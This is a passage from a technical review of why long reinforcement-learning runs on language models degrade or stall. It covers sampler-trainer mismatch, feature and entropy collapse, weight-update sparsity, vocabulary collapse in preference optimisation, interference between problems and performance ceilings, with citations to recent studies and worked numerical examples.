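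In every model, masking whole responses gained less than half a point over no correction. The masking used the product of the token ratios, so this does not directly test Trust Region Masking, which uses the worst token. The training problems were also easier than those in most of the runs that collapsed. The effect of mismatch seems to range from a modest loss of accuracy to total failure, depending on the model, the task and the length of training.

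Developers of large models already filter out responses whose token probabilities differ too much between the sampler and the trainer. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes discarding a whole sequence if any single token differs too much. *P1-VL* (2026), on a model for physics olympiad problems, describes rejecting whole sequences based on the product of the token probability ratios. That product can grow exponentially with length, which makes it hard to choose one threshold for both short and long answers. These reports show that the mismatch is a practical concern, but they don't isolate how much the filtering helped.

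### Separating these failures from feature collapse

The analyses above track rewards, token probabilities, response lengths and gradients. They give strong evidence that trust regions can fail in language models. But none of them uses feature rank, dormant units or a probe task, so they give no evidence that the features had collapsed when this happened.

The causes appear at different times. If the sampler and trainer have the same weights, numerical mismatch can move the probability ratio away from 1 before the first gradient step, but collapsed features can't. In the collinear-gradient argument, updates on other tokens later push the ratio past the limit. The clipping error for common and rare tokens and the build-up of small differences over a long response can both occur even when features are rich.

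The causes could still be connected. If sharp curvature amplifies rounding errors, a network that is losing plasticity might also develop a larger mismatch. Researchers could test this by saving checkpoints throughout a run, running each on the same text, and measuring its mismatch, curvature and feature rank. A correlation would suggest a link, but stronger evidence would come from adding a penalty that keeps the features from drifting, as Moalla and colleagues did for PPO, and checking whether the mismatch also falls.

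Mismatch might also damage the network through hundreds of steps of bad updates. The partial recovery in one VeXact comparison run suggests that the model could still learn after its first decline, though nobody measured its plasticity. A direct test would be to switch a checkpoint from a failing run to an exactly matched sampler, then compare how well it and an earlier checkpoint learn a probe task. If they learned equally well, the failure would come from the training software, and fixing the sampler could be enough to rescue the run.

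## Do a language model's features collapse during RL?

A language model's features can collapse during RL, at least when the learning rate is too high. In one of Gan and colleagues' web agents, the features of a late layer collapsed almost to a single direction within 15 rounds of GRPO. It is much less clear whether long training at a safe learning rate has the same effect, because no published study appears to have tracked feature rank through thousands of RL steps in a language model.

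### How the learning rate changed the damage

Gan and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a model for text and images. They used MiniWoB, a collection of short web tasks that involve clicking, typing and choosing from menus, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. The main experiment was a grid of 18 GRPO runs with the smaller model, which received each page as text. The runs differed in learning rate, KL penalty, clip limit, random seed and starting model. Each trained agent then attempted five versions of each of 11 tasks, for a total of 55 episodes.

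Only the learning rate made a clear difference, and that difference was for the worse. The table covers runs that started from the supervised model and had no KL penalty. The last two columns give the effective rank at layer 35 and how often the most probable next token was the same as before RL, both measured by running each model on the same 1,999 situations.

| Learning rate | Success | Effective rank | Same top token |
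|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before RL | 49.1% | 9.2 | 100% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.7% | 10.1 | 100% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 33.3% | 1.2 | 7–50% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 13.9 | 0% |

The gain at the lowest rate was two extra episodes. Six runs with that setting and different seeds averaged 49.7%, so the gain was probably luck.

The two higher rates damaged the agent in different ways. At the middle rate, features in the late layers lost nearly all their variety while those in earlier layers kept theirs, and the agent still completed a third of its episodes. At the highest rate, the agent completed no episodes and never chose the same next token as the original model, even though its features were more varied than before RL. Its features had the highest rank of the four agents, so monitoring rank alone would have missed the failure.

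Both agents failed mostly because they wrote invalid actions, which happened in 63% of episodes at the middle rate and 98% at the highest. Neither had learned to cheat by ending tasks early.

### Repairing the agent with its old weights

To find out which weights caused the failures, Gan and colleagues restored one group of weights to its values from before RL, left the rest as trained, and tested the agent again, a method they call grafting. The groups were the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors; the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text; and the MLP layers, which process each position separately. As a control, they restored random sets of weights, each as large as the attention group. The table shows success rates on medium-difficulty tasks, where the original agent scored 37.1%.

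| Weights restored | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 11.4% | 0% |
| Random sets (average) | 19.3% | 0% |
| Embedding | 14.0% | 0% |
| Attention | 37.1% | 0% |
| MLP | 40.0% | 2.9% |
| All | 37.1% | 37.1% |

At the middle rate, restoring either attention or the MLP layers repaired the agent completely. Each repair left the other group's changes in place, so neither set of changes was enough to break the agent on its own, and the damage seems to have come from the combination. The embedding had moved furthest from its starting values but had almost nothing to do with the failure. At the highest rate, restoring a single group never repaired the agent, so the damage was spread across the model.

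Each score comes from only 35 episodes, but the difference between 11% and 37% is large, and the attention and MLP grafts also beat 95% of the random grafts. The test is good evidence of where the damage was, but weaker evidence that low rank caused the failure, because restoring weights changes much more than the rank.

### Why rank stopped tracking skill in the larger model

Gan and colleagues also measured rank on the tasks that GRPO could improve. The 4-billion-parameter agent started with a rank of 6.9 and a success rate of 20%. Its rank was 7.1 in a run that reached 42% success and 3.2 in a run that got worse. They interpret this as a sign that rank rises and falls with skill, but an increase of 0.2 while success doubled is weak evidence that rank rises with skill.

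At 8 billion parameters, the feature rank no longer tracked the agent's success. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the rank fell from 13.6 to 1.9, but the most probable token stayed the same in 95% of situations and the agent's success rate did not drop. In another run at that learning rate, the success rate fell from 47.3% to 36.4%. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rank rose to 19.6 and the agent failed completely, as the smaller agent had.

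One possible explanation is that effective rank depends heavily on the directions with the most variation. Suppose a layer's features vary equally along ten directions, so their effective rank is 10. If training adds an eleventh direction with 500 times as much variation, the rank falls to about 1.15 even though the original ten are unchanged. If the output layer gives little weight to the new direction, the model can keep choosing the same tokens.

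In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that the directions in which a model's features vary most can matter very little. Removing the top ten directions from the features of a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy on science questions only from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. Even a very low effective rank therefore doesn't show that a model has lost the features it needs.

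### What is known about longer runs

The web-agent experiments show the effect of the learning rate rather than the length of the run. At the middle rate, the agent still scored 50.9% after the first round and then fell to between 35% and 40%, so the damage came early. A schedule that raised the learning rate gradually and then lowered it also prevented lasting damage at moderate peak rates. Controlling the learning rate well might therefore prevent this kind of collapse, at least in short runs.

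Li and colleagues came closest to measuring whether features collapse over a longer run. They followed Tülu, an 8-billion-parameter model, through its public post-training checkpoints. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It then fell steadily during RL with verifiable rewards, while the model's answers became less varied.

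This supports the idea that RL narrows features, but narrowing can be useful. Li and colleagues saw rank fall during a phase of pretraining when models got better at answering questions that depend on longer stretches of text. They didn't train the Tülu checkpoints on a probe task, so their decline in rank during RL could reflect specialisation, lost plasticity or both.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, connect effective rank with later learning. They put one model through general, mathematics, code and safety training in turn. Its effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58 of the maximum, and its score after a fixed amount of training on a new task fell from 71.0 to 60.7.

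This result calls for caution. Its stages used SFT. Other sequences added preference training, but none used online RL. Most runs trained small add-on matrices in models of about a billion parameters, and the paper gives few details of individual runs. Both quantities decline over the four stages, so they would correlate whether or not one causes the other. Whether RL itself makes later tasks harder to learn is a separate question, and answering it requires probe tasks after RL.

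### How little RL changes the weights

The evidence from long runs is better for weights than for features. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after training. RL and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with GRPO for more than 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

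Much of this is a rounding effect. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so small changes disappear from the stored weights. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted any change below 0.00001 as no change, so a weight that doubled from 0.000008 to 0.000016 would count as unchanged.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked which weights had changed, using a test that adjusts to the size of each weight. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL, compared with at most 19% after SFT. In a model trained with RL for more than 3,000 steps, 38% were unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity in the weight updates disappeared. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained with a more precise number format and got identical performance with no sparsity.

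The direction of the weight changes is more informative than their number. A weight matrix acts most strongly along its principal directions, and its largest singular values measure how strongly. Zhu and colleagues found that RL barely rotated these directions or changed the singular values, while SFT changed both much more. This held for the long training run and for agents trained on web research, software engineering and online shopping.

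Their explanation starts from the small policy change in each RL step, which limits the size of the weight change $\Delta W$. A standard result then limits how far any singular value $\sigma_k$ can move:

$$|\sigma_k(W+\Delta W)-\sigma_k(W)|\le\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$$

The norm on the right is the largest singular value of the change. If a singular value is 10 and this norm is 0.05, the new value must lie between 9.95 and 10.05. But thousands of changes this small could add up to a large one, so the theory alone doesn't guarantee stability over a long training run.

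Zhu and colleagues argue that the pretrained weights steer the updates away from the principal directions. To test this, they rotated the internal coordinates of two layers without changing what the model computed. Separate RL runs normally changed many of the same weights, but in the rotated layers the overlap fell to the level expected by chance. A fine-tuning method that forces updates into the principal directions often collapsed early at higher learning rates, while ordinary low-rank fine-tuning was more stable.

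Researchers disagree about the rank of the weight changes, but their findings can both be true. Mukherjee and colleagues found the rank to be more than 99% of the maximum, whereas *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a single direction recovers much of the reasoning gained from RL. For example, a change with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 0.1 has rank 100, but its largest direction holds 99% of the total squared size. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses effective rank, which accounts for the size of the singular values, and finds that it varies with the training method. In deeper layers, effective rank was lower after supervised training to predict the environment than after RL.

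None of these measurements rules out feature collapse, because a small change in weights can have a large effect on features. In the web agents that lost nearly all their late-layer rank, the weights had moved by only about 0.1% of their original size. In another agent, trained at the highest rate with a KL penalty, the weights moved by 0.2%, yet the agent had the same result as the original in all 55 episodes. The effect of the weight changes on the model's outputs evidently matters more than the size of the changes.

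### Why RL stays close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's mild effect to the source of its training data. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and both A and B are correct. RL can reach full reward by removing C and keeping A and B in the same ratio, so that A rises to 0.625 and B to 0.375. The KL divergence from the original model is then 0.22. SFT on examples that all give answer B produces an equally accurate model, but the divergence is 1.20.

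Policy-gradient RL with a correct-or-incorrect reward provably converges to the fully successful policy nearest the starting one if the set of possible policies has a simple convex shape. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so the proof supports the pattern but doesn't guarantee it.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no KL penalty. Models trained with RL and SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks, but the RL models kept far more of their earlier skills. The KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language-model runs and 96% in a small image-classification experiment.

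The advantage came from training on the model's own outputs. RL that learned only from correct answers behaved like GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like SFT. In the image experiment, SFT forgot even less than RL when its labels stayed as close as possible to the original model's predictions.

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast inside the model. It identified the directions in activation space linked with repetitive text and with sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. SFT moved these directions substantially, while training on rewards mostly left them in place and changed how often the model entered those states or how strongly they affected its output.

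These results are good evidence that RL with moderate settings preserves what a model has already learned. However, they concern forgetting and the shape of existing behaviour, so they don't show whether the model can still learn new things.

### Why GRPO's gradients have few directions

GRPO's updates may be narrow even when the features are not. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, start from GRPO's use of a single advantage for every token in a rollout. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, the gradient for a group of $G$ rollouts is

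$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\psi_i$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ and $\psi_i$ is the weight change that would make the whole rollout more probable. Each rollout therefore contributes one direction, however many tokens it contains.

Mishra and colleagues measured these contributions every 50 steps while training a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. The effective rank was about 2 with two, four or eight rollouts per group. The fact that advantages in a group sum to zero doesn't explain this result by itself, because eight rollouts with unrelated gradients would still span more than two directions. They suggest that rollouts for the same prompt have similar gradients, which their theory makes plausible but doesn't prove.

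Mishra and colleagues also predict that the learning signal fades as the rewards in each group become more alike. When a model solves a problem half the time, a group of eight rollouts has a 0.8% chance of receiving identical rewards, which produce no gradient. When it solves the problem 95% of the time, the chance is about 66%. They leave measuring the decline over long training to future work, and no one appears to have published such measurements. In their runs, the gradient's rank stayed near 2 throughout.

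A low-rank gradient doesn't imply that the model's features have collapsed. The rank describes the gradient from one group at one step, and different prompts can change the weights in different directions. A shrinking gradient may just mean that the model has learned to solve its training problems.

### Vocabulary collapse in preference optimisation

Preference optimisation can cause a more extreme failure that effective rank would not detect. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to rank fixed sets of responses. Llama-2-7B learned to pick the best of four responses in 99.5% of unseen sets, but when generating text, it almost always repeated the meaningless token "textt". Similar collapses occurred in 14 of the 17 model lineages tested, although in a few of these the model cycled through forms of one word.

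The cause was a shift that training added to the final features in every context. If $h$ is the original feature vector, $b$ the shared shift and $W$ the output weights, the token scores become

$$W(h+b)=Wh+Wb$$

The same tokens therefore gain the same amount in every context. If the original model's top-scoring token is 20 points above "textt", a shift that raises "textt" by 10 points relative to that token leaves it on top, but a shift of 25 points makes "textt" the top choice.

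The ranking loss barely opposes this shift because it depends on differences between responses. In four collapsing runs, the shift lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65 for both good and bad responses, but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7.

Several interventions give strong evidence that the shift causes the collapse. Adding the shift to an untrained copy of the model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the token scores reduced the share of broken responses from 100% to zero. Collapse also depended on the loss function. Models trained with standard DPO did not collapse even after three times the usual training, but SimPO, which averages scores over tokens and has no reference model, caused collapse when all the weights were trained for that long.

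Effective rank doesn't change when the features of all inputs shift by the same amount, because the calculation subtracts the mean first. Such a shift might explain how the web agents trained at the highest rate kept varied features but still produced useless output. Comparing their average features before and after RL would be a simple test.

*ECHO* also suggests that long runs can collapse even at modest learning rates. When training updated all the weights, the time of collapse depended on the learning rate summed over the run. From two earlier runs, Li and colleagues predicted that another would collapse between steps 200 and 300, and it did so by step 250. If GRPO followed the same rule, 50 rounds at 3 × 10⁻⁶ would bring a model as close to collapse as 15 rounds at 10⁻⁵.

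It is uncertain whether a language model's features would collapse during online RL, because these experiments used fixed responses. In GRPO, the model trains on its own responses, so one that started repeating a token would usually fail, and the next update would make it less likely. But if the model collapses so far that every rollout fails, all the advantages are zero, and without a KL penalty GRPO has no gradient to reverse the collapse.

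## Why do long RL runs on reasoning tasks stop improving?

Long RL runs on reasoning tasks usually stop improving because their rollouts no longer contain much to learn from. Developers have gotten several stalled runs to improve again by changing the data, the length limit or the reference model while keeping the weights. That would be hard if the network had lost its ability to learn. Lost plasticity could still slow these runs, but studies of plateaus have mostly inferred it from other signs rather than testing for it with a probe task.

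### Telling the explanations apart

At least five explanations predict the same flat reward curve. For each one, the table gives an observation that would support it and a change that should restart learning if it is correct.

| Explanation | Supporting observation | What should restart learning |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Rollouts for the same prompt are near copies | More varied sampling or direct control of entropy |
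| No reward differences within groups | Most groups are all correct or all wrong | New problems of intermediate difficulty |
| Unlearnable problems | Some rollouts are correct, but success on those problems stays low | Better preparation before RL |
| Interference between problems | Success rises on some problems while it falls on others | More training on the neglected problems |
| Lost plasticity | Later checkpoints learn a probe task more slowly | A repair to the network, since new data alone would not be enough |

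Several of these can occur together. Entropy collapse, for example, also removes the reward differences within groups.

### When every rollout gets the same reward

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent rollouts provides no learning signal with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

When a group of sampled answers all succeed or all fail, methods that score each answer relative to its group get no training signal from that group. For groups of eight, the probability of this rises from under 0.01 at a success rate of 50% to about 0.85 at 2% or 98%. A run therefore loses training signal as the model masters its problems, while the hardest problems provide little signal from the start.

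Larger groups help less than they seem to, because a batch of fixed size holds fewer of them. Suppose a batch has room for 768 rollouts and the model solves every problem 98% of the time. With groups of 8, the batch covers 96 problems, and about 14 groups contain both a success and a failure. With groups of 32, it covers 24 problems, and about 11 of the groups do. This may be why *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found almost no difference between groups of 8 and 32 when the total number of rollouts was fixed.

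Choosing problems better made more difference. Khatri and colleagues got higher projected final scores when they left uninformative groups out of the loss, and again when they permanently dropped problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time. Uninformative groups can also do harm. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that these groups still contribute to any KL penalty or entropy bonus, so those terms gain influence as the reward signal shrinks.

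Filtering can't supply new problems, though. He and colleagues trained an early version of their 32-billion-parameter model on a problem set that had worked well for smaller models. The model's score on AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose slightly, then fell back to its starting level after 300 steps. A more varied set with additional hard problems gave better results under the same settings.

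### How entropy collapse feeds itself

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding for 2,400 gradient steps, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

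A simple curve linked validation accuracy $R$ to the average entropy per token $H$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depended on the model and the data, but three RL algorithms produced the same curve. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.65$, for example, accuracy rises from 0.29 to 0.43 as entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.1. The remaining fall to zero adds only 0.02, bringing accuracy to its ceiling of $b-a=0.45$. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to just the first 36 steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point on average.

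The fit alone doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau, because a model that had learned everything it could from its training problems would also become confident and stop improving. Cui and colleagues caution that the curve may not be universal, since runs with other models or with data from other policies have shown different patterns.

Entropy falls because RL mostly reinforces tokens that the model already favours. For a simplified policy with a separate score for each token in each context, one update at learning rate $\eta$ changes the entropy by approximately

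$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Suppose the model chooses token X with probability 0.8 and token Y with probability 0.2, and only X leads to a correct answer. The expected reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 for X and −0.8 for Y. The covariance is about 0.07, and entropy falls by 0.07 times the learning rate. If only Y led to a correct answer, entropy would rise by the same amount. Models tend to favour tokens that work, so the covariance is usually positive. It stayed mostly positive throughout a run that Cui and colleagues monitored, and entropy kept falling.

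The decline also becomes harder to reverse as it continues. If an alternative approach has a probability of 0.2, about 17% of groups of eight samples contain no example of it. Once its probability drops to 0.02, 85% of groups contain none, so the model is rarely rewarded for using the alternative, even if it works.

Training repeatedly on the same rollouts speeds this up. In He and colleagues' experiments, the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter model declined gradually with one gradient step per batch, and the model still scored well after 2,700 steps, with 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. With two or four steps per batch, entropy soon fell close to zero and scores no longer improved consistently.

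Some of those runs had split each batch into smaller pieces, which makes gradients noisier, so the researchers also tried equally small batches with only one step on each. Entropy didn't collapse early in these runs, which suggests that outdated rollouts were the main cause of the early collapse. Extra passes over each batch also sped up feature collapse in Moalla and colleagues' PPO agents, although the language models in the entropy experiments became too certain rather than too random.

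### Keeping the rollouts varied

A fixed entropy bonus is hard to tune. He et al. tried five strengths. Entropy still collapsed with the weakest, and with the other four it eventually rose so sharply that the model failed. At the same strength, entropy fell on one set of mathematics problems and rose on another. They also tried an adaptive bonus, which switches on only when entropy drops below a target of 0.2 and changes strength at every step. It worked better, but entropy was still unstable with four gradient steps per batch.

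Sampling at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, also produces more varied rollouts. At a temperature of 0.6, entropy started very low or fell almost to zero within about 100 steps, and learning later stalled. A temperature of 1.0 gave slower early progress in some runs but better final results.

Other methods change how far particular tokens can move. Clip-higher raises PPO's upper clip limit, which lets rare tokens gain more probability. Cui and colleagues instead target tokens with high covariance, the ones that lower entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method removes the gradient from a small random selection of these tokens, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to those with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of an RL training library, gives average mathematics scores for a 32-billion-parameter model:

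| Method | Average score |
|---|---:|
| GRPO | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 52.2 |

These gains are better evidence that entropy collapse holds models back than the fitted curve is, because the researchers intervened on the collapse directly. The network could evidently learn more than it did under ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model gained less, 2.0 points on average. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that clip-higher alone was not enough for a search agent.

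Low entropy and lost plasticity are different conditions, although He et al. describe entropy control as a way to preserve "learning plasticity". *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on other prompts, which suggests that some of the entropy loss is specific to the task. The paper also linked severe entropy collapse to poor calibration, meaning the model's confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right.

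### What NVIDIA's resets did

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improving through eight successive runs. They trained it on mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following for about 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues put the length of NVIDIA's prolonged training at about 2,000 steps. *Scaling Up RL* mentions "hundreds of thousands of steps", but that would leave less than 10 seconds per step on the 32 GPUs it describes.

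When the researchers simply extended the first run, its coding score dropped sharply. They then did a hard reset, making a recent copy of the policy the new reference for the KL penalty and clearing the optimiser's running averages. Validation scores improved again with the same training setup. The effect of later resets is harder to judge because several coincided with other changes, such as new data, a penalty for responses that failed to end, or more rollouts per prompt.

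By the end of training, the model had gained 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning, because the original model often answered in the wrong format.

A hard reset makes the current policy the new reference but doesn't change the policy's weights, so it can't repair a network that has lost plasticity. If the policy starts learning again after a reset, something other than lost plasticity must have been limiting it. The most likely cause is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its reference. The NVIDIA researchers observed that this penalty could come to dominate the loss. A reset removes the penalty, at least until the policy moves again.

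He and colleagues saw a similar obstacle in their second training stage. A KL penalty with ten times NVIDIA's coefficient drew the policy back towards the original model, and the policy's AIME score barely improved. They dropped the penalty. NVIDIA kept a small one because it helped preserve entropy and stability, and used resets to stop it from limiting the model's improvement.

Stale optimiser averages may also have contributed, since the NVIDIA researchers reset them together with the reference policy. Nikishin and colleagues saw almost no benefit from resetting the optimiser alone, but their agents were much smaller. To separate the two effects, researchers could restart copies of one stalled checkpoint with only the reference policy reset, only the optimiser reset, or both.

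### Problems that stay unsolved despite correct answers

Models never get better at some problems, even though they occasionally solve them. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that models initially solved less than 10% of the time. They call a problem unlearnable if it had at least one correct rollout during training but its success rate ended below 10%. The table shows what percentage of the hard problems fell into each group. The rows don't add up to 100 because the remaining problems fell into different groups across three repeated runs.

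| Model | Learned | Unlearnable | No correct rollout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6 | 30.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2 | 16.7 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6 | 21.9 | 37.7 |

A shortage of correct rollouts can't fully explain this. In one experiment, every group contained one correct rollout and seven wrong ones, with earlier successes replayed where necessary, but the unlearnable problems still lagged behind. Groups of 64 rollouts, supervised training on correct solutions, looser clipping and removal of the KL penalty did not close the gap either.

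Easy and unlearnable problems already differed before RL. Chen and colleagues used the initial model to compute the gradient from correct rollouts on each problem. Easy problems had similar gradients, so progress on one should help with others. Unlearnable problems had gradients unlike those of almost any other problem, so training on other problems did little to help with them.

Many of their correct rollouts also contained faulty reasoning, according to another language model that graded them. Reinforcing a lucky answer teaches the model little it can reuse. Chen and colleagues attribute both findings to flawed representations in the model, but lucky answers might explain part of the pattern without such a flaw.

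The initial model was already weak on these problems, so they are not evidence that RL reduces plasticity. In longer runs, the reward on some of them eventually jumped while validation performance fell. The network could apparently still fit those problems, but in a way that didn't generalise.

Additional training between pretraining and RL might help. In models that had received 20 billion tokens of it, the gradients for hard problems were more similar to those for other problems. This comparison didn't test whether the hard problems had become learnable.

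### How learning one problem can undo another

Gradients can also conflict. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, estimate how an update on response $y$ to problem $x$ changes the log-probability of response $y'$ to problem $x'$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

If $y$ is correct and has a positive advantage, a positive dot product makes $y'$ more likely too. A dot product near zero barely changes the probability of $y'$, which fits the isolated problems that Chen and colleagues found. A negative dot product makes $y'$ less likely, which Nguyen and colleagues call negative interference when $y'$ is a correct answer.

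Average accuracy can rise even as success rates on some problems fall. Researchers often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose training raises one problem's success rate from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers another's from 0.01 to 0.001. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.45, but pass@256 falls from 0.96 to 0.61. The second problem also provides far fewer correct rollouts for later training.

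Nguyen and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. In the run they tracked most closely, pass@1 rose steadily, while pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Performance with many attempts was lower after GRPO in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

One cause was that RL shifted the Qwen2.5-Math models from reasoning in code towards reasoning in ordinary language, which worked better on the training set. The shift applied to all problems, including those in Minerva, a quantitative benchmark where code had worked better. Performance on Minerva declined when the models were given many attempts.

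Nguyen and colleagues connect their results to plasticity loss. As training went on, each update had a larger effect on a fixed set of responses from the base model. Probability ratios on those responses moved further outside the clip limits, although clip violations within the training batch stayed stable. This resembles the churn that Tang and Berseth found in smaller agents. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the growing effect as a sign that gradients for different problems were becoming more alike.

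However, the effect could have grown without any loss of plasticity. The fixed responses became less likely as the policy changed, and a token's log-probability is more sensitive to changes in its score when the token is less likely. Raising a token's own score by 0.1 increases its log-probability by about 0.005 if its probability is 0.95, but by about 0.05 if its probability is 0.5. Measuring gradient similarity directly would help settle this, and a probe task would show whether learning had slowed.

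SELF, a proposed remedy, trains only on problems where the model's most probable answer is wrong, and penalises the model for losing the base model's responses. On Minerva, GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 11.6% to 29.4% but lowered its pass@256 from 66.9% to 60.7%. With SELF, the scores were 30.4% and 71.7%. The choice of problems and penalty was therefore responsible for much of the drop in pass@256.

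### What a performance ceiling means

Progress also slows in healthy runs. Khatri and colleagues model performance $R$ as a function of training compute $C$:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting performance, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 0.35 with a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours and $B=2$. It reaches 0.56 after 8,000 hours, 0.595 after 16,000 and 0.606 after 32,000. The last doubling of compute adds only about one percentage point, even though training is working normally.

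The longest run with the ScaleRL recipe trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours and no KL penalty. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted performance in the second half. The forecast for a larger mixture-of-experts model also held over 7,100 steps. ScaleRL filters out uninformative groups and problems that the model has mastered. It also caps the weight of tokens with large probability ratios instead of removing their gradients.

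The ceiling $A$ is specific to a model, recipe and set of problems. Raising the response limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, as did larger batches and a larger model. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the output layer, which reduces training-inference mismatch, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. When He et al. doubled their response limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens partway through a run, continuing from the same weights, AIME accuracy immediately began to rise.

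Whether a run seems to have stopped improving also depends on the test. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, while scores on held-out problems from the training dataset kept rising.

A ceiling may not be visible in data from early in a run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a curve that rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and never levels off. Both fitted the training data almost perfectly, because the sigmoid usually flattens only at compute levels beyond most research budgets. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute used for the fit in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning.

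The long run by Khatri and colleagues provides some evidence against a sudden, large loss of plasticity in its second half, because such a loss should have pushed scores below the forecast. A gradual loss from the beginning would be harder to detect, because it could lower the fitted ceiling. The validation problems also came from the same dataset as the training problems, so the result doesn't show how easily the model could have learned a different task afterwards.

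## What goes wrong in long RL runs of multi-turn agents?

Agents that act over many turns fail in some ways that single-turn models mostly don't. Their reasoning can stop depending on the task they are given, their entropy can rise sharply instead of collapsing, and training can make correct actions less likely. Interference between similar rollouts seems to be part of the cause, much like the interference in small PPO agents. But researchers have mostly measured these agents on their training tasks, so it is hard to say whether the agents also lost plasticity.

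### What a multi-turn episode adds

An agent's context mixes its own writing with text from the environment, such as search results or web pages. The training code usually excludes the environment's text from the loss, but all of the agent's later tokens depend on it. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found that two models assigned lower probability to their own responses with each extra round of search results. Agents must also write their actions in an exact format, or the environment can't carry them out.

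The reward often comes only at the end, which makes it hard to credit individual steps. Suppose eight rollouts begin with the same useful search, but only two answer correctly. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These advantages sum to zero across the eight rollouts, so the shared search gets no credit for finding the right document.

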